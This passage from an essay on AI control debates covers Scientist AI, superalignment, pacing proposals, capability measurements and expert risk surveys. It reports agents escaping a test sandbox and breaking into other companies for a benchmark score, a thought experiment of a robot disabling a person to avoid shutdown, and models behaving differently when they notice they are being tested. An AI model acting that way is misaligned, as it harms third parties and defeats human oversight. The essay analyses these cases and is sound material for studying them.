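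A defender of Russell can answer that a well-designed machine would never become that confident, because people's wishes change and people often don't know what they are. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* similarly advises against building AI on learning methods that don't represent their own uncertainty. This helps, but the larger problem is that the game begins with a robot that already cares only about the owner's wishes, and developers can't yet reliably give a large language model that goal, or any other. Russell's proposal is a good description of what to aim for, but it doesn't explain how to get there with the systems companies now train.

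### An AI that answers questions

Bengio proposes building an AI that has no goals, which would avoid the problem of choosing them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that the danger comes from agents, meaning systems that plan and act on their own, and propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

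If a hospital asks an agent to reduce infections, the agent might order supplies and rewrite the staff rota. A Scientist AI would estimate how likely each measure is to work and leave the hospital to decide what to do. Because it wouldn't pursue any goal, it would have no reason to gain resources or stay switched on, so the argument from instrumental convergence wouldn't apply to it.

The obvious objection is that competitors will build agents anyway, as they already have. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on Anthropic's internal platform. A company that sells only advice will struggle against one whose product does the work. A good question-answerer is also fairly easy to turn into an agent, using a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that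 would best achieve some goal and carries out that action.

Bengio and his colleagues anticipate part of this, since they also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail on other people's agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the system would block the action if that chance was too high. To do this for a superintelligent agent, the guardrail would have to understand the world about as well as the agent does. A guardrail with no aims wouldn't need a supervisor for the same reason an agent does, so it might avoid the endless chain of supervisors that Gumbau Mezquita describes. Nobody has shown that training can produce a system that capable without giving it any aims.

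The guardrail would still protect only the companies that chose to install it. The objection about competitors therefore shows that building a Scientist AI wouldn't be enough without some way to restrain everyone else, but it doesn't show that a Scientist AI would be uncontrollable.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described making superintelligence safe as an open research question. They argued that "we have to get it right" because stopping its creation would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

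Two months later OpenAI announced a plan to do so, which it called superalignment. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike would lead the work, using a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. They hoped to solve the core technical problems in four years. OpenAI admitted that nobody knew how to steer a superintelligent AI or keep it from going rogue. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check it carefully, and then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align its more capable successors.

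The programme lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to human-level AI and that experience would have to guide them (Neowin, *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*). This is evidence about OpenAI's priorities but hardly evidence against the plan, which nobody had yet been able to try properly.

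By 2026 AI systems were good enough to help with safety research, and companies now use them for it routinely. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using AI agents to search for situations where a model misbehaves. At Anthropic, Claude leads about a quarter of AI research and development. Infobae reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work received 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and 12% of the part that AI agents directed. These shares understate the effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training large models. But the agents can also speed up work on capabilities, and most of the computing power they directed went to work other than safety.

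The main objection is that people would have to trust the helpers. A helper with slightly wrong aims could write alignment research that looks sound but passes those aims on to its successor. A helper could also mislead people without plotting to. If training has taught it to please its reviewers, it may write what persuades them, whether or not it is true. Reviewers might not notice either problem, because they asked for help with research they found too difficult. If nobody corrected such failures, even a small chance of one in each generation would add up over many generations.

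Supporters can reply that the first helpers don't have to be superintelligent, and that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. This is clearly true in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof line by line, whoever wrote it. But alignment has no comparable quick test to confirm that a model will stay honest once it could get away with lying.

Developers can at least monitor what their AI agents do. Infobae reports that Anthropic's monitors looked at more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic takes this to mean that individual agents rarely misbehave. This is reassuring about the kinds of misbehaviour that monitors recognise, but METR, which evaluates AI models, doubted in October 2026 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

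OpenAI admits that a model may notice it is being tested, and that each generation gets better at spotting artificial settings that fooled the last. In its own results, models that often reason about how a test works respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one might have expected them to behave better under observation. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative.

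AI systems that help with alignment research may be too slow, even if they are trustworthy. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment. But he thinks AI could also cause an avalanche of advances in basic model training as soon as 2027. He thinks alignment research probably won't move fast enough to make all of them safe to use, so he wants limits as well as help from AI.

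### Asking for a brake

Pachocki was not the first person in the industry to say this. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its model training, and Altman said the industry might have to pace development.

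A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including Pachocki's. The signatories didn't say that development should slow down yet, but by asking for these tools they conceded that the industry didn't have them.

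They turned to the government because no lab can easily slow down alone. The labs face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. A lab that pauses loses customers and staff to one that doesn't, and it can't be sure what its rivals are doing in secret. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI had already asked in June for an international organisation that could slow development.

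AI company leaders became blunter in the autumn. Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* quotes Pachocki, who wrote in September that alignment and monitoring were not good enough for labs to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train AI systems without a strong case that people would keep control of them. But The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing more advanced models while their leaders called for a slower pace.

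On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence work, went further in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraints, or over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are in every field. Yet he strongly believed that the industry could build technology that gives everybody more power over their own lives, if it left its "default path". Nobody knows how to measure "1,000 times smarter", but the two views are consistent if Wang expects control to come partly from not building such a system.

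Wang didn't say what the industry should do differently. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, agreed with the post's main point but noted that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down or asked the government to make it. Fithian suggested stopping the training of new frontier models at once and negotiating a deal with China. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) records the general reaction to the post. Wang replied to that reaction by saying that Meta had delayed a model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted every lab to spend most of its computing power on serving customers rather than on self-improving AI.

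Dario Amodei is more hopeful, writing in an essay of 30 November that the risks can never be zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small." The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint seems fair for superintelligence, because careful work on present systems can't show that the same care will be enough for much more capable ones.

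One objection to a slowdown in the United States is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If so, a slowdown at American labs would also slow Chinese labs somewhat. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

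### How to measure a limit

A shared limit needs something that every lab can measure. Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and a lower number means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that these models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

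He wants labs to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He expects the main current methods for checking alignment to get worse, and models to become more aware of when they are being trained or tested.

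On 30 November, Altman and Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They conceded that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, and that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore want a limit on how much smarter than people AI becomes, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. In 2023 they had treated its arrival as nearly impossible to stop. They still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, though, and Altman described the limit as a "high-level idea" in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

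Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He conceded "uncertainties about alignment" and concluded from them that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thinks perplexity would be a poor limit by itself, because it measures only the first stage of training and leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Labs could also game it, and a limit on the first stage would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

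OpenAI's own graph supports him. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although almost three years of progress separate them. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress, including the first models trained to reason at length. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their perplexity, which is partly why he wants other measurements too. He has not proposed a number or a date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

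Another option is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and leave them free to use the rest for safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies could not get round by relabelling their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI development. Under such a rule, a lab could still use its existing models to study alignment, but it would have to wait longer for better ones.

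## The view that control is an ordinary problem and the danger is overstated

Some experts see no need for a brake of this kind. Their reasons differ widely, and someone can reject any one of them and still accept another. LeCun thinks clever machines won't want to rule. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will gain power slowly, however clever it becomes. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, says the labs cannot build a superintelligence, and the linguist Emily Bender doesn't think "artificial intelligence" names a definite thing.

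### A robot that fetches coffee

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta before founding AMI Labs, thinks people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published in Scientific American in 2019, argues that intelligence helps an animal or machine pursue goals but doesn't supply them. Humans want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured ancestors who did, whereas AI systems did not evolve, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Female Asian elephants, for example, are very intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear ranks. LeCun later made a similar argument, reported by The Decoder, that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss.

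Critics reply that a machine could seek power without having a drive to do so. Stuart Russell gave an example in an online debate with LeCun. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but it can press a button that disables that person. If fetching the coffee brings a reward of 10 and the chance of a switch-off is 5%, the expected reward is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 for leaving the person alone and 10 for pressing the button. The robot therefore presses the button, even though it has no survival instinct or hostility toward anyone.

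LeCun answered that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would not be so foolish as to give it such a goal without safeguards. A penalty of 1 for pressing the button would be enough, because pressing it would then be worth only 9. In general, if the goal is worth V, the chance of a switch-off is p and the penalty is c, the robot leaves the person alone when c is greater than p × V. If the goal is worth 1,000, a penalty of 1 is too small, because pressing the button is worth 999 and leaving the person alone is worth 950. Designers could make the penalty very large, but they would also have to define everything it covers, such as hiding the switch or talking the person into leaving the room. LeCun is right that the robot's behaviour depends on its whole objective, but nobody has solved the engineering problem of writing a safe objective for a very capable system.

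*Don't Fear the Terminator* itself contains an example of dominance as a means to something else. Male elephants fight for it because only the strongest get to mate. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about animals in general. Instrumental convergence requires only that a system have some goal that people might interfere with, so it is compatible with LeCun's claim that intelligence supplies no goals.

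The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave each side some support. The agents did not need a built-in wish to dominate to attack other companies. But the damage was limited and OpenAI could respond to it, as LeCun would expect.

LeCun also expects engineers to make AI safe gradually. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he wants systems with built-in guardrails, and that he compares AI's risk to that of aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. The comparison works for AI only if early failures are survivable and resemble the later ones.

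LeCun's optimism about control also depends on building a different kind of AI. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, AMI Labs is working on "world models", which would understand the physical world and its constraints. He says these will be more powerful and more controllable than large language models (LLMs). The leading labs still build mainly on LLMs, which he says will never reach human-level intelligence. If he is wrong and they do reach it, they won't have the guardrails he has in mind.

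He also has an argument that doesn't depend on the design. Koçak and colleagues report its premises from his appearance on Fridman's podcast. The first is that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and the assistants will block such attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The second is that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

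The spam filter works only if the assistant is on its owner's side, so this part of the argument assumes that somebody has solved alignment for the assistant. On the spread of breakthroughs, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind, which suggests that leads are short. But even a short lead can be a large advantage when progress is fast. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lab six months ahead has systems that can complete tasks about three times as long. Nobody knows whether that would be decisive, but a six-month lead will give a bigger advantage if progress speeds up.

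LeCun told the public affairs broadcaster TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get all their information through AI. Releasing models openly would reduce that danger, but it would also make it harder to withdraw a model that turned out to be unsafe.

### Cleverness is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet, which they also consider normal technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than their Stone Age ancestors because they have better tools and institutions, not better brains. The essay argues that a very capable AI would likewise have only the power that people gave it or failed to keep from it. On this view, an AI system that books business trips should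 have a spending limit and no access to the payroll, however clever it is.

The essay also answers the paper-clip story by pointing out that companies try out new systems on small jobs before they trust them with large ones. A machine that misread its instructions badly enough to turn everything into paper clips would fail at those small jobs long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good reply to the worry that a machine will take its orders too literally, but it's less convincing about a machine that understands its orders, has other aims and behaves well while people are watching.

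Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have plenty of time to build controls, because adoption is slow. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* describe four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the LLM. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early adopters use the product to write simple apps. People and organisations change how they work only later. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because their owners had to rebuild them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden jump, so they favour resilience, which means preparing institutions to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week will survive a cyberattack, whether it comes from a criminal gang or an AI agent.

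One objection is that competition pushes companies to weaken their controls. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that unsafe products often lose, citing self-driving cars, where Waymo has outlasted rivals such as Cruise that had serious accidents. Their argument holds when an accident is easy to see and the company that caused it suffers the consequences. It is weaker when one company gains from cutting corners and much of the harm falls on others, as when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. Aguirre's slow chief executive is a harder case, since the company gives up control because the AI performs so well.

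The other objection is about speed, and it is stronger now than when the essay came out. The argument about slow adoption applies to hospitals, factories and offices, but recursive self-improvement would happen inside AI labs, which adopt their own products immediately. A lab could in principle build something far more capable than people before most hospitals had decided whether to buy the previous year's model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

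Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a system inside a lab still has only the access people give it. They would be right to focus on access, but OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. Better security might have stopped those agents, though the essay and its critics disagree about whether it would stop a much more capable system. Resilience is worth having either way, but it can only help with harms small enough for institutions to survive.

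### Growing what nobody can design

On 9 September 2026, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport (2026) replied the next day in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He says nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether one is possible. If one is possible, it is "many, many key technical innovations away", and making LLMs bigger won't be nearly enough. He thinks the labs avoid this difficulty by claiming their models will work out the remaining innovations, which he calls a warmed-over idea from the 1960s.

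Newport thinks the labs can do harm. He compares OpenAI's hacking experiments to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind and wants governments to intervene. But he thinks the danger comes from reckless people using fairly ordinary technology, and that normal safety rules would prevent it.

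LeCun agrees with Newport about LLMs. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026, he described people who expect LLMs to lead to superintelligence as "LLM pilled", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He granted that LLMs are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. Unlike Newport, he has said that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years by another route. If LeCun is right, the failure of LLMs to reach superintelligence would only delay the control problem.

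Newport's claim that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence can mean that nobody could write down a design for one, or that nobody could produce one. The first is true, and the labs would admit it. But people often make things they don't understand. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Today's models are also "grown", as Yudkowsky and Soares say, and nobody could have written down a design for their abilities. So the lack of a design is poor evidence that superintelligence is far off, though it is good evidence that people would struggle to control one.

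Newport's remark about making LLMs bigger may be right, but the labs also use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, give them tools and run them in large groups. A better test of his argument is whether these methods are still producing new abilities, and whether AI systems are helping to build their successors.

### The record of 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude then helped shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. AI systems proved several other well-known conjectures in the same few months.

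METR's time horizons give a more systematic measure. To work one out, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. For 80% success, tasks must be shorter. If β is 0.6, for example, they must be about a fifth as long.

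*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) collects the estimates up to February 2026. The last row adds METR's November result.

| Model | Released | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
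| Best public model in METR's November 2026 tests | 2026 | 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks |

The figures for the latest models are rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. But the table would still show improvement after allowing for any plausible error.

Measurements have also begun to show the loop that Newport calls a trope. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess after 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, and that AI itself contributed about 80% of the speed-up. The true rate, METR thought, could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the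 public version of METR's findings. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

The METR study changed some forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI will probably become better at research than the best human teams in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. In August, the one among them who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. They assume that the loop will keep speeding up, which a single doubling of pace can't establish.

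This record is evidence against Newport's view of self-improvement. AI systems now do a measurable share of the work of building their successors, so self-improvement is no longer just a rhetorical device. The record is also strong evidence against the idea that LLM-based systems had nearly reached their limits. It doesn't show how many more breakthroughs a superintelligence would require, or that AI systems could make them.

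### From proofs to judgement

Most of the evidence for fast progress comes from tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may be less general than it looks. Faster progress in these fields is to be expected, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers and so works best when a computer can check them quickly. A computer can check a proof this way, but it takes months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

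METR tried to measure the difference by asking models to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. But METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from a year earlier, when it rated models "clearly below the bar". Models' judgement seems to be improving too, though from a lower starting point.

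Data from real work show a similar gap. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam, a technology writer, calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks give task lengths more than 30 times higher.

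Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Dividing METR's 27 hours by ten gives 2.7 hours, close to the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete about half the time. The remaining gap is therefore mostly in reliability. Agents can often finish a long job, but they fail at short ones much more often than the benchmarks suggest.

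Naam adds that progress at the 80% success level has been much slower than forecasts predicted. OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%), so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both people who expect normal technology and people who expect an intelligence explosion can cite these results, because the agents are unreliable but improving quickly.

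Present training improves AI systems fastest at skills whose results can be checked quickly. Hacking is one of these, because it is clear at once whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked. Writing code and making AI systems more efficient are also fairly easy to score. Keeping power over a society is harder to check, because it would require secrecy, long plans and the cooperation of many people or machines, and mistakes might not show for months. Proofs of famous theorems are very weak evidence that AI systems can do that. The 2026 record therefore gives more reason to worry that AI systems will get out of their restrictions than to predict that they could then take over.

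### Ten events and no single score

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, although people use it as if it did. This objection would apply even if scores on every benchmark kept rising. An opinion piece on the South African site ITWeb similarly objects that intelligence could mean speed, recall, reasoning or sound judgement in an unfamiliar situation, and that the word "superintelligence" merges these into one property that somebody can simply increase. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Stephens quotes in *AI as Normal Technology*, also consider superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

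AI progress is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares AI capability with temperature. One degree Celsius always represents the same increase in heat, but no scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same improvement. METR's time horizon is measured in hours, but a model that goes from 20-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks has not necessarily become twice as capable. A claim that AI is "improving exponentially" therefore describes a particular measure, and the same progress might look like a straight line on another.

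If this is right, some common arguments for catastrophe need more support. Nobody could predict superintelligence by extending a single curve, and Good's argument would be less certain, because a machine that gets much better at designing machines need not improve at diplomacy or war. Some abilities may also have low ceilings. No player can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, and Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because so much depends on chance. If the abilities that bring power have low ceilings, even a brilliant machine might not be able to overpower people. Nobody has shown where those ceilings are, though, and human mathematicians were evidently not close to the limit in mathematics.

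The objection doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible. Athletic ability isn't a single quantity either, since sprinting and throwing a javelin require different things, yet a champion decathlete will beat almost anyone in all ten events. Similarly, Bostrom's definition requires only that a machine perform well above the best human at practically every kind of intellectual work. Each kind is compared separately, so nobody has to combine them into one score or decide how much each is worth.

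It also doesn't follow that people could control such a machine, or even a much less impressive one. The ITWeb piece says that an unreliable system can do major harm if people give it access, authority and too little oversight. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *Don't Be Fooled by This Summer of AI Hype*, similarly argue that poor security was the real problem in the summer's hacking incidents, and that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They are right that OpenAI was responsible. But poor security explains how the agents could get out, not why training had produced agents that would break into other companies for a test score. Two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they also wrote that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they appeared.

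A machine with uneven abilities may be harder to control than one that is equally capable at everything, if it is very good at finding security holes but poor at judging when to use them. But treating intelligence as a set of separate abilities suggests a practical approach, in which developers test for the ones that would let a system escape correction, such as breaking into computers, deceiving its supervisors or copying itself. They can do this without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

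## What surveys of experts show

Distinguished experts hold almost every position in this dispute, so quoting them can't show how common each position is. Surveys can, but their results seem to contradict each other. In one, about 3% of AI researchers mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. In another, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The results differ mostly because the surveys asked different questions, and partly because different people answered them.

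### Four ways to ask about extinction

The higher figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports their answers.

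Nearly all respondents answered two questions about very bad outcomes. In the first, they were to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

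| What people gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run effect, assuming machines outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

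The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, and a journalist could call either figure the average.

The medians in the second and last rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by all of them together, yet the group asked about losing control gave a median twice as high. People were assigned to the groups at random, and the same gap had appeared in 2022, so it probably comes from the wording, since naming a cause makes the disaster easier to picture.

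Wording affected the forecasts of AI progress even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but they gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

The most extreme example of a wording effect comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament, where members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% in one format and about 1 in 15 million in another. The second format asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. If AI researchers are equally sensitive to wording, their 5% might just mean "small". Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts this in *FAQ* (2025), her defence of them. She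 argues that someone who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that the many people who answered 10% or 50% can't all have meant a tiny number. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. Her arguments make it unlikely that most respondents meant one in a million, but they don't show that 5% is a precise estimate.

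About 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. In a smaller group of 671, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% of those who answered another question wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Researchers were split on which speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic, with 35% choosing slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed.

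All of these results are now three years old and predate most of the progress described in the previous section. Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 wave were "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the extinction question to 241 language models and still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for researchers.

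### Who answers, and who doesn't

Several researchers criticised the survey after the results came out in early 2024. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" point of view, and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions included no explanation of how AI would cause extinction.

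These complaints about the questions are reasonable, but they don't explain the high numbers. Only the first question in the table asked people to assume such machines, and 38% of the answers to it were 10% or higher. For the three questions without that assumption, the share was 41% to 51%. The estimates went up when AI Impacts did name a mechanism, loss of control.

Other critics worried that the respondents might not represent the field. AI Impacts was partly funded by groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, and people who share that view might be more likely to reply. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, as she generally does with requests for work from strangers, and suspected that junior researchers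 were more likely to respond.

Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk, and that AI Impacts offered payment to attract people with no special interest. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people already committed to preventing extinction can't have produced that figure.

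This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it weakens the 5% as an expert judgement. Some who answered could hardly remember thinking about the subject, and Dietterich doubts that most respondents did any careful risk analysis. Grace says the forecasts are rough and that experts' predictions are often inconsistent. She claims only that they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey supports that claim well, but it can't show what the other 85% of researchers would have answered.

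Self-selected groups with an interest in the subject give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question before an event on AI and extinction. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The wording and the date account for some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend, so it was not a random sample.

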